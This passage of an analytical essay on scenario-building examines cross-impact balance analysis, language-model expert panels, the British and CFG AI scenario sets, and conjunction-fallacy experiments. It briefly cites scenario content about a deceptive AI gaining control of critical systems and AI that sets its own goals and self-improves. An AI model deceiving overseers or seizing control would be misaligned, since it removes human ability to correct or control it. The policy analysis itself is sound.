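| Fast, high, light | Control | Control |
| Fast, low, heavy | Capability, job loss | Job loss |
| Fast, low, light | Job loss | Job loss |
| Slow, high, heavy | Job loss | Capability, job loss |
| Slow, high, light | All three | All three |
| Slow, low, heavy | Control | Capability, control |
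| Slow, low, light | Capability | Capability |

Without rivalry, every combination has at least one driver that does not fit. To see what happens next, the analyst changes each such driver to its highest-scoring outcome and repeats the test, a procedure Weimer-Jehle calls succession. Starting from fast capability, high job losses and heavy state control, state control slows capability, and job losses then fall. The government relaxes its control, capability speeds up again, job losses return, and the government reimposes control. These six steps lead back to the starting combination. The two combinations outside this cycle lead into it. Because the number of combinations is finite, succession always ends in either a consistent combination or a cycle.

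Now suppose foreign rivalry favours fast capability by +3, and nothing in the country affects the rivalry. Even under heavy control, fast capability has a total of +1 and slow capability −1, so "fast, high, heavy" becomes the only stable combination. With a score of +2 instead, the two capability outcomes tie and the combination is only just stable. At +1, the cycle returns. Experts may find it hard to defend a score of 3 over a score of 1, so an analyst should test both.

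Cross-impact balance analysis suits subjects in which people understand the direction of many influences but cannot measure them. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page by ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute that developed the method, lists energy, climate and sustainability research as typical fields. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes using the method to find possible stable futures for interacting global systems.

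### Why consistency is not probability

Without foreign rivalry, none of the eight combinations is consistent, yet the country must always be in one of them, so their probabilities still add up to 100 per cent.

An inconsistent combination can also last a long time. Suppose a change in state control takes six years, a change in job losses takes two and a change in capability takes one. Each driver changes twice in a full cycle, so the cycle takes 18 years. The country spends six of those years with fast capability, high job loss and light control. Deleting inconsistent combinations would remove a situation that a finance ministry might have to deal with for six years.

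The scores do not contain enough information to calculate a probability. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every score in a matrix by the same positive number leaves the consistent combinations unchanged, so a score of +2 does not correspond to any particular increase in probability. An analyst also cannot get a probability by counting how many starting combinations lead to a result. With foreign rivalry, all eight starting combinations lead to "fast, high, heavy", but only because the matrix takes the rivalry as given, and the storyline cannot be more probable than the rivalry.

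*Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) objects to cross-impact methods without probabilities because risk analysts usually want an estimate that may be higher than the true risk but not lower. Counting only the harm in consistent combinations of drivers doesn't guarantee such an estimate. The paper proposes a method that accepts several kinds of probabilistic statement about drivers and how they depend on one another.

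Researchers can simulate a matrix thousands of times, but Ross (2026) cautions in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* that the share of runs reaching an outcome is not that outcome's probability. He describes such simulations as structured expert judgement projected forward in time, useful for exploring and testing plans but not equivalent to an economic model validated against data. The simulations can still show that two assumptions conflict, or that a storyline depends on one disputed score.

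### Effects that need three drivers

Suppose tax revenue from wages falls and a government promises not to raise other taxes, not to borrow more and not to cut spending. It can keep any two of these promises, but not all three. A morphological workshop that checked only pairs would accept every pair and so fail to rule out the impossible combination of all three.

Cross-impact balances allow several drivers to act on another at once, but they add the effects together, so they cannot represent some interactions. For example, two rival governments might sign an AI treaty if both have fast capability or both have slow capability, but refuse if one is ahead. Let a and b be the scores that fast and slow capability at home give to signing, and let c and d be the corresponding scores for the foreign country. A treaty between equals requires a + c and b + d to be positive, so all four scores must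 add up to more than zero. Refusal when one country leads requires a + d and b + c to be negative, so the same four scores must also add up to less than zero, which is impossible.

An analyst can fix this by adding a driver for the balance between the two countries, with outcomes such as "ahead", "level" and "behind". Weimer-Jehle proves that extra drivers and outcomes of this kind let the method represent any system with a finite number of states. But somebody has to realise the effect exists first.

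Cross-impact analysis has the same difficulty. Gordon acknowledges that important interactions may involve three or more events and that asking about them would greatly increase the work. For ten events, asking how every pair jointly affects each remaining event would add 360 questions to the original 90.

### Language models in place of experts

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, tried to reduce this work by using a language model in place of human experts. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to simulate a panel of five specialists on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. They instructed the simulated experts to disagree and not to converge too quickly, but required them to settle on one answer for each question.

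The panel chose 15 drivers with three outcomes each, which requires 1,890 scores, and gave each score a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross then simulated 10,000 paths from 2025 to 2050, varying the scores at random and varying them more where confidence was low and for later years. They also added random shocks to the matrix and to the totals it produced. A second simulated panel, with ten stakeholders such as industry and consumers, chose one of four shortlisted paths. A third panel turned that path into numbers for energy models.

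The panel also recorded one effect that involves three drivers. Fast permitting does more to strengthen the electricity grid when public acceptance is high. Ross and Ross entered this as a special rule that adds 1 to the relevant score.

Ross and Ross argue that the approach could produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, and they kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts so that others could trace each decision. But they report no comparison with a matrix made by human experts, so their study does not show how closely the two would agree. All five specialists came from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right. Ross and Ross mention a panel of different models as an alternative. They also caution that a consistent path may still make little sense as a story. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

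*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared panels of language models with human panels on a different kind of judgement, estimating risks. In the largest disagreement with two of the human panels, the models estimated 51 to 61 per cent and the humans 30 to 39 per cent. The human experts had noted that the task in question was easier than the time people first took to solve it suggested, which may explain part of the gap. These were estimates of individual quantities, and a model could match experts on those and still misjudge how one driver affects another.

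### Five ways to misjudge an interaction

A scenario builder can miss a common cause, an offsetting response or a bottleneck. They can also get a delay wrong or assume that a relationship between drivers will hold after a regime break. A storyline with any of these mistakes can still pass a consistency check.

Foreign rivalry could be a common cause if it both sped up AI development and led the government to take control for military reasons. Workshop participants who saw AI capability grow quickly alongside heavy government control might record only a direct effect of capability on control, and wrongly expect slower AI development to remove the pressure for control. If they never listed rivalry as a driver, the calculation could not reveal the mistake because, as Gordon warns, the analysis completely excludes any influence missing from the list.

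Missing an offsetting response can make a temporary situation look permanent. In the worked matrix without rivalry, state control slows capability and keeps the cycle going. If the team overlooks this effect and enters a zero, "fast, high, heavy" becomes stable. The team then reaches the same storyline as a team that included foreign rivalry, but for a different reason. The simulation by Ross and Ross may have a similar weakness. Their panel judged that poor progress on emissions would lead to stricter climate policy. But they let policy change at random between periods and locked it while the other drivers adjusted, so, as they describe the procedure, poor progress could not make policy stricter.

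Adding scores together can hide a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits the whole however fast the other inputs grow. With foreign rivalry and light control, fast capability has a total of +4. A severe electricity shortage, scored at −3, would still leave the total at +1, even if new data centres had no power. Weimer-Jehle shows how to represent a condition that requires two inputs together, by scoring a missing input at −2 and an available one at only +1. An analyst can use larger numbers if other influences would still outweigh the shortage, but must first recognise that electricity is essential.

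Delays can matter even when every influence is judged correctly. If the government in the earlier example took one year to change its controls instead of six, the matrix would be the same, but the full cycle would shrink from 18 years to 8. Each period of fast capability, high job loss and light control would last one year instead of six. Analysts can use succession rules that let faster drivers react first, and Weimer-Jehle notes that these rules may change the cycles but never the set of consistent combinations. Checking for consistency alone therefore cannot show whether a policy response will come in time.

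Finally, a regime break can reverse an influence. Heavy control may slow AI development while the government acts as a regulator, but speed it up once the government owns the developers and wants to overtake a rival. If heavy control favours fast rather than slow capability, with a score of +2, the cycle disappears and "fast, high, heavy" becomes stable without a separate score for rivalry. Experts who base their scores on how regulators behave today would miss this reversal.

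Ross proposes giving each regime its own matrix and comparing the results. His illustration also varies the size of the random shocks between regimes, so the results do not isolate the effect of the changed influences. Each run keeps the same regime throughout, so the comparison can show how a country with state-owned AI developers might differ from one that only regulates them, but not when or how one would become the other.

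## How two published sets of AI scenarios were built

Two organisations have used morphological analysis to build scenarios about AI and have published records of how they did it. The British Government Office for Science published its first set as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). Both started with far more combinations of drivers than anyone could write up. They discarded combinations that seemed implausible or less useful, and gave no probabilities for the scenarios they kept.

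### From 32 combinations to five

The office built its first set in 2023, in time for the AI Safety Summit Britain hosted that November. It consulted more than 70 experts, listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable the most advanced AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. The team wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030 for each of the five. Capability, for example, could improve gradually under human oversight, or AI could reach roughly human-level general ability, set its own goals and improve itself. The team called this two-way split unrealistic but needed it to limit the combinations to 32.

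They then checked the 40 pairs of outcomes and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these, and the office chose five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The team then replaced the extremes with scores from 1 to 5 and wrote the stories.

The methodology chapter does not list the 19 combinations that failed or the pairs that ruled them out. There may have been very few of these pairs, because ruling out just four of the 40 can leave exactly 13 combinations. Without this information, nobody outside the project can check whether a single disputed judgement removed a future they care about.

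The Government Office for Science published which outcomes its experts found "most strongly coherent" with each other. They matched low capability with open access, because smaller developers can catch up when the leaders slow down, and high capability with controlled access and low international cooperation. They matched less safe systems with both high capability, because safety work lags behind fast progress, and low capability, because misuse can spread among many weaker systems. "Coherent" therefore cannot mean "more probable", since unsafe systems cannot be more probable than they are overall under both high and low capability.

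One of the five chosen scenarios, *AI Disappoints*, combines low capability with tightly controlled access and fairly safe systems. The experts found the opposite most coherent on both points. The office could still include the scenario because its test removed only the least believable combinations. But a reader who sees the five side by side cannot tell that some fit the experts' judgements much better than others.

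### The 2026 revision

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science replaced the set with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The new set keeps the five uncertainties, renaming some, and adds a sixth by separating labour displacement from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. Each uncertainty now has a five-point scale covering the outcomes the office considers plausible for 2030. Even a score of 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

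| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In *Augmented Growth*, AI can do most of what a remote worker does (3 for capability). Companies adopt it widely (4), but customs, laws and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, so it displaces few workers overall (2). Allied countries agree on safety standards (5 for cooperation), and AI systems generally do what their operators intend (5 for security). *Transformation Economy* has the same capability score and an almost identical description of what AI can do, but unemployment rises to recession levels. Two American companies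 dominate the market, and most firms use AI to replace staff rather than to produce more.

The office states that it used the same methodology as in 2023, but its methodology chapter describes the elimination only for the original set. For the revision, the chapter describes reviewing the uncertainties, rewriting the evidence with the help of workshops and peer review, and using the new scales as a framework for the stories. It mentions no new shortlist or vote. Six uncertainties have 64 combinations even if a team considers only the two ends of each scale, and 15,625 if it uses all five points.

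The 2026 scenarios appear to be a revision of the earlier set rather than the result of a new test of all the combinations. Four of the five have a direct predecessor. The office added *Augmented Growth* to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and merged the one that scenario replaced into *Take-Off*. As part of the merger, it lowered the safety score of *Take-Off*'s predecessor from 4 to 1. The office may have repeated the elimination without describing it.

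Separating jobs from adoption exposed a weakness in the first set. In 2023 job losses were part of the uncertainty about use, so the consistency check, which compared pairs of uncertainties, could not reveal a conflict between job losses and use. *AI Disrupts the Workforce* therefore passed the check with a score of only 3 for use. In 2026 the office raised the score to 5 for the scenario's successor, *Transformation Economy*, explaining that many more firms would have to adopt AI before it displaced so many workers.

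### Does better AI mean more use?

The Government Office for Science generally assumes that higher capability leads to higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. The scores follow this assumption, with adoption at 1 or 3 where capability is 1, and at 4 or 5 where capability is 3 or 5. The office acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if access were restricted or if laws, organisations and culture hindered its use, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. The 2023 set included a scenario of this kind, *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the 2026 set has none.

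The Department of Health and Social Care assumed AI would be highly capable and chose *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* from the set for its own exercise. It wanted to examine how deeply the health system would adopt AI, but all three scenarios are rated 4 or 5 for adoption. A hospital computing plan could do well in all of them and still fail if patients or regulators refused to accept AI. The department did, however, adapt the scenarios and test them with clinicians and regulators.

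Some of the links in the office's evidence run in both directions. International cooperation makes AI more secure, but insecure AI may also frighten governments into cooperating. *Augmented Growth* depends on this second effect, because dangerous incidents bring about its shared standards and much of its progress on safety. Its security score of 5 describes only the end of the story. A minister who looked at the score alone would miss the dangerous years before it and the possibility that the same incidents might lead to mutual suspicion instead of a treaty.

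The office also deliberately left new UK government interventions out of every scenario, so that departments could test their policies against the scenarios. This is a sensible way to design a test, but it means that every story assumes something the office itself considered implausible. In 2023 it wrote that nobody should imagine the government doing nothing until 2030. In *Transformation Economy*, income tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises without any reform. The story shows the pressure that a British government might face, but not how the government would change the outcome.

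### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

CFG worked on its set from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 parameters that could change important decisions about policy, investment or research, and narrowed them down to nine that were meant to be as causally independent as possible. Each was a yes-or-no question about whether the following would exist:

- AI agents that can reliably do routine office work
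- automated AI research
- adequate guardrails against misuse
- scalable alignment, meaning a way to keep AI systems to their developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge their work
- a narrow American lead over China
- one developer clearly ahead of all others
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
- escalating rivalry between the United States and China
- a binding international safety agreement

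CFG cut its list to nine parameters by removing those it considered too far upstream or downstream in the chain of causes. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, whereas the British office made them a separate uncertainty a year later. The upstream parameters it dropped included a global recession, a public backlash and a disruption of Taiwan's chip exports, any of which could affect several other parameters at once. CFG notes that a crisis over Taiwan could set off a recession, slow the growth of computing power and make an arms race more likely. Leaving out such parameters makes these links easier to overlook.

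Nine yes-or-no parameters have 512 combinations. CFG looked for pairs and triplets it could exclude and lists four:

| Combination removed | Reason given | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no scalable alignment | Alignment is less critical when AI is less capable | Relevance |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, without an international agreement | The first two cannot both be true | Plausibility |
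| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy | Relevance |
| Escalating US-China rivalry without automated AI research | Governments would not escalate without it | Plausibility |

CFG does not say how many combinations remained after it applied its rules. If these were its only rules, the two based on plausibility would leave 336, and the two based on relevance would reduce that to 210. CFG then sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups with similar storylines. This step shrank the set more than the rules did, and it relied on the team's view of which differences mattered to policymakers.

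Twenty outside experts then reviewed the drafts, and their comments led CFG to change at least one assumption about how drivers interact. CFG had expected a state-backed race for advanced AI to lead to acute conflict. Some reviewers thought the rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff. The *Arms Race* scenario therefore has two endings, *Hot War* and *Multipolar World*. The other four scenarios, *Plateau*, *Big AI*, *Diplomacy* and *Take-off*, also have two endings each.

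The written rules contain some errors. For open-weight models, CFG says it left out futures without large-scale misuse, but its notation removes those with inadequate guardrails, which CFG wanted to keep. More confusingly, CFG defines a "narrow" American lead in two conflicting ways. In the table of parameters, it means that the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, but in the elimination rule, it means that the United States is at least a year ahead.

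Whether the rule makes sense depends on which definition is used. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of every competitor, so if that developer is American, the US lead over China cannot be less than a year. The rule therefore correctly removes a contradiction under the first definition, but under the second it removes a possible future in which one American company is far ahead of everyone.

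Even the first definition causes problems if a Chinese developer leads. If "less than a year ahead" includes being behind, the rule excludes every future in which a Chinese developer has a clear lead and there is no international agreement. If it does not, those futures get the same code as a wide American lead. Either way, a policymaker using the nine parameters could not examine a clear Chinese lead separately. The British office, by contrast, mentions in its outlook for *Slow Burn* that China might overtake the United States.

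### Can rivalry come before automated research?

The rule about US-China rivalry bears most directly on AI developers and governments. CFG assumed that AI would not escalate as a national security priority without the exponential gains that automated research could bring. CFG counts research as automated once AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold, even if nobody uses them that way. It counts rivalry as escalating once both governments have launched big projects to beat each other to a decisive strategic advantage. Such a project could be an investment of more than $10 billion, the nationalisation of companies or a far-reaching public-private partnership.

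Evidence that the Government Office for Science had gathered by June 2026 allows a partial test. The Office reports that countries increasingly treat AI as a national security imperative and that arms-race dynamics are already visible. It describes the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as effectively public-private partnerships, which may meet CFG's definition. For the United States, it describes a policy of seeking global leadership, private investment in infrastructure and military contracts worth millions, but no government project that clearly meets the definition. It also reports that AI speeds up key parts of developers' work and cites one moderate breakthrough, but it does not claim that the whole research process has become three times as fast.

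On this evidence, CFG's reason for the rule looks wrong, because governments were already treating AI as a security priority before anyone had shown that research was automated to the required degree. But the combination that the rule excludes had not clearly occurred, because it was still in doubt whether the American half of the definition had been met. Even a huge American government programme later in 2026 would not refute the rule. CFG's parameters record only whether something happens in a storyline, not when, so the rule allows a future with rivalry in 2026 and automated research in 2028. The rule as CFG applied it would be refuted only if the rivalry escalated and automated research had still not arrived by the end of the storyline, around 2032. The absence of automated research would also be hard to prove, because CFG counts abilities that a company has never used.

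There are good reasons to doubt the rule even before the result is known. A government might start a large project because it wants to be first to automate research, or because it fears that its rival will be. In CFG's own description of a Taiwan crisis, the loss of chips would slow AI development but make an arms race more likely. The British office wrote a scenario close to the excluded combination. In *Open Frontier*, conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of computing power, AI speeds up research without fully automating it, and the world splits largely into American and Chinese spheres of influence. A reader who used only CFG's set might conclude that slower AI progress would calm the rivalry, but it might instead leave two frightened governments competing for scarce chips.

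### The missing probabilities

The Government Office for Science says the likelihood of its scenarios is outside the scope of its work. It argues that people cannot resolve deep uncertainty by calculating probabilities or collecting more data, but that scenarios can help them prepare anyway. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and discuss the decisions that might lead to it.

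Leaving out probabilities helps keep unlikely scenarios from being ignored. A department that saw "5 per cent" beside *Take-Off* might never ask what it would do if a deceptive AI gained control of critical systems. It also avoids false precision, a real danger when builders know so little about how their drivers depend on one another. The British set presents two further difficulties. Its scenarios may overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent. Each scenario also assumes no new British policy, so any figure would describe a world that the office does not expect.

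But a department with a limited budget still needs some idea of how likely each scenario is. A safeguard that costs £1 billion and would prevent a £20 billion loss in only one scenario is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 5 per cent chance of happening. If the office gives no figure, officials have to make their own estimates, perhaps by treating the five scenarios as equally likely or by worrying most about the most vivid one, and nobody can check whether those estimates were reasonable.

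Both builders also judge likelihood without giving numbers. The British office expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, so it must think *Open Frontier*, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, less likely than not. In 2023 the Government Office for Science listed superintelligence, reached through AI that repeatedly improves itself, among its "wildcards", which it called possible but not likely by 2030. *Take-Off* now includes a slightly less extreme version, with rapid self-improvement and AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Readers cannot tell whether the office moved the idea into a scenario because it had become more probable or because it would be a useful test.

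CFG estimated how AI would perform in each scenario on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks on which the best score in 2024 was 0.75. For the end of 2025, it gave *Take-off*, its fastest scenario, a score of 1.21. CFG notes that this was also the median prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting website. This early match does not make the scenario's later events likely, but a reader unaware of it could easily mistake the whole scenario for an outlier.

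Readers also cannot judge how likely a scenario is from how much the two sets agree. CFG drew on *AI 2027* for its upper limits on computing power, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote that storyline, were among CFG's experts. CFG regarded the first British set as support for its choice of method. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs advised CFG and also advised the British office on its 2026 revision. Sharing knowledgeable advisers is reasonable, but if both sets contain an arms race, that is weaker evidence that one is likely than if two unconnected teams had arrived at it.

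The builders could provide more information without giving every scenario a percentage. The British office could estimate how likely high adoption is if capability is high, and CFG could estimate how likely rivalry is without automated research. Experts could then debate one link at a time, and users could see which scenarios depend on the most doubtful links.

Most importantly, the builders could distinguish futures they consider improbable from those they chose not to write about. The eight British combinations that lost the vote had already passed the test for coherence. In 2023 the office also deliberately left out largely favourable futures because it wanted difficult cases for policymakers. It added the more favourable *Augmented Growth* in 2026 for balance. Neither decision is evidence about whether a favourable future had become more likely.

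CFG says it left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because cases of misuse were more relevant to policy. As a result, every remaining combination that includes powerful open-weight models also includes large-scale misuse. An official who took the set as evidence about these models might decide to ban them. To judge a ban fairly, the official would also need to consider the futures CFG left out, in which people use such models without causing a catastrophe.

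## Experiments on how people judge detailed stories

When scenario builders publish no probabilities, readers have to supply their own. Psychologists have studied how people do this, mostly with stories a sentence or two long. In many experiments, adding a detail made a story seem more probable, although under the conjunction rule an added detail can never raise a story's probability.

### An invasion of Poland

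Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, report an experiment with 115 forecasters at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The forecasters came from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more.

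The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers) was 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high. Both were still tiny, so the added detail did not lead the forecasters to expect a crisis.

They made a smaller error of the same kind about oil. They gave a 0.22 per cent chance to a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, but 0.36 per cent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Students in Canada gave a 2.2 per cent chance to a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but 3.1 per cent to a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood.

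An invasion is only one way relations might break down. A forecaster who reads only about the break has to think of a reason for it, while one who also reads about an invasion can picture the break at once. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first judgement raises the second. Suppose an invasion has a 1 per cent chance and would lead to a break 40 per cent of the time. The chance of both is only 0.4 per cent, but the 40 per cent makes the story convincing.

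To test whether the causal link mattered, Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58 per cent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the person over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr G., the share choosing the combination fell to 29 per cent. Each fact was as likely as before, but Mr G.'s age could not explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

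Motives work in a similar way. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. In one group, 23 per cent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. For a second group, the finding was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50 per cent ranked it above drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely and is one people would not have thought of themselves. This is a problem for scenario builders, because a good storyline is supposed to reveal links that readers had missed. A reader may find it far-fetched that a government would seize AI companies, but much less so after reading that the government can no longer pay pensions.

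Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, offers a simpler explanation, in which a plausible claim and an implausible one "average out". In its example, a prediction that President Reagan would support unwed mothers sounds more believable with the added claim that he would cut support to local governments. Averaging probably explains some errors but cannot explain all of them, because an average can never be higher than both of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a runner whose best time for the mile was 4 minutes 6 seconds, and almost half ranked "a fast second half and a mile under 4 minutes" as more likely than either event alone.

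### Did people misread the questions?

Critics have argued that participants in such experiments reason well enough but take the words in their everyday sense. Much of the argument concerns Linda, a character who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most students chose the second. But someone who sees the two statements side by side may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make the second a reasonable choice.

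Tversky and Kahneman tested this by varying the question. They also varied a question that asked students to estimate how many men in a survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one.

| Problem | What participants did | Participants | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | Chose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Linda | Rated both statements from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
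| Linda | Rated both, with the first reading "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Linda | Chose which statement to bet on | 60 | 56% |
| Linda | Rated both, after several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |
| Heart attacks | Estimated percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Heart attacks | Estimated percentages, including the share over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Heart attacks | Estimated numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
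| Heart attacks | Estimated numbers out of 100, including the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Spelling out the first statement cut the error from 82 to 57 per cent, so wording evidently matters, but more than half of the students still made it. Doctors made it even more often when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91 per cent ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together as more likely than the untypical one alone. Of 62 doctors, 60 said afterwards that they had taken a listed symptom to be one among several, so they had not assumed that the typical symptom was absent.

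Some critics suspect that these results arise because the word "probability" has looser meanings in ordinary speech. The heart-attack question did not use the word, and neither did a game with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. Participants chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it turned up within 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so the longer sequence could never turn up without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent bet on the longer sequence, apparently because its mix of colours was closer to the die's.

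Changing from percentages to counts had a larger effect, cutting the error from 65 to 25 per cent. Critics see this as further evidence that the original question misleads people. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting makes it easy to see that the older men with heart attacks are part of a larger group. The 31 per cent in the table gives their view some support, because those students still worked in percentages and only had to estimate the second group as well. On either view, anyone who asks readers about a storyline should first ask in how many of 100 possible futures each part happens, and then in how many they all do.

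Tversky and Kahneman wrote the problems in their tests to provoke the error, and they acknowledge that the results do not show how common it is in general. Adding a detail causes the error only when it fits with the others. Participants judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either half of the sentence. Consistency checks used in scenario building remove stories whose parts clash, so they probably leave the ones that readers are most inclined to overrate.

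### When detail is information

The argument about wording barely applies to the Istanbul experiment, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question and had nothing to contrast it with. But the forecasters asked about Poland may have learned from the question that an invasion was a serious route to a break. Any who had not already thought of it could reasonably raise their estimates. On this view, the other group made the mistake, and its estimate of 0.14 per cent was too low because its members had failed to imagine such a route.

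The experiment cannot show which group was further from the truth. It shows that the two sets of estimates are inconsistent, and that a detailed story can either mislead readers or correct an oversight. An oversight of this kind does not excuse the doctors or most of the students who judged Linda, since they had both statements in front of them.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned this dependence on description into a general theory. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different ones. In their model, the judged probability that hypothesis A is true rather than hypothesis B is

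s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a person finds for a hypothesis as described. Replacing a general description with a list of its components, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase its support.

Tversky and Koehler report experimental evidence that unpacking a hypothesis into specific cases raises its judged probability, and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. In an invented example, a reader finds support of 2 for "constitutional government breaks down" and 8 for "it survives". The judged probability of a breakdown is its share of the total support, or 20 per cent. Unpacking the breakdown into a coup, a stolen election or permanent emergency rule raises its support to 4 and its judged probability to 33 per cent, although the event is the same. Unpacking only survival, into a tax reform, a court ruling or a change of government,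 raises survival's support to 14 and lowers the judged probability of a breakdown to 12.5 per cent. With both sides unpacked, it is 22 per cent, close to the original 20.

In the Linda problem, separate groups of students rated the chance that Linda was a bank teller at 3.3 out of 9, and the chance that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist at 3.9. The two statements describe the same event, but the second mentions feminism, which fits the description of Linda.

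Unpacking differs from adding a condition, because "a coup or a stolen election" covers more futures than "a coup", whereas "a coup after a stolen election" covers fewer. A storyline can cause both kinds of error. Besides adding conditions, it makes one route to the outcome vivid while leaving all the ways of avoiding the outcome in a single vague lump. (Splitting an outcome into stages that must all occur may produce the opposite error, with estimates that are too low.)

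The theory also predicts that people's probabilities will add up to 100 per cent when they choose between two possibilities, and to more when they judge three or more separately. Suppose exactly three outcomes are possible, and each has support of 2 when a person considers it alone. If "one of the other two" has support of 3 instead of 4, each outcome receives 2/(2 + 3), or 40 per cent, and the total is 120 per cent. Tversky and Koehler found that such totals exceed 100 per cent by more when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies, which fits the results for counts in the table.

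### Tetlock's experts imagine the end of Canada

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, tested whether the exercises sold by scenario consultants cure overconfidence. He had experts work through sets of scenarios for the future of Canada, including its disintegration, and of the Japanese economy.

According to the economics website Econlib (2006), summarising results from Tetlock's 2005 book, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards, they judged almost every outcome more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent on average. Tetlock's explanation resembles support theory. An expert starts with the abstract idea that Canada might break up, then imagines Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario, and Alberta considering closer ties with the United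 States. With each step, it becomes harder to keep the other possibilities in mind.

LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book of the same title, adds that more detailed scenarios made the problem worse. The effect was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed as they were. It was also larger for specialists than for people working outside their own field, perhaps because someone who knows Canadian politics well can think of more ways for the country to break up.

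Tetlock also divided his experts by their style of thinking. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea and hold on to it, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes were the better forecasters in his study overall, but the exercise hurt their judgment more, especially when they were working on their own specialty. Hedgehogs were less affected because they stubbornly dismissed the stranger scenarios.

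The two groups also corrected themselves differently. When shown that their probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent, hedgehogs tended to return to the ones they had given before the exercise, so it had little lasting effect on them. Foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during it. Suppose a fox first gave Canada a 20 per cent chance of breaking up and an 80 per cent chance of surviving, then raised these to 63 and 95 after the exercise, a total of 158. Scaling them down to total 100 gives about 40 and 60. The fox's estimate of the chance of a break-up has doubled because the fox imagined it happening, without any new evidence.

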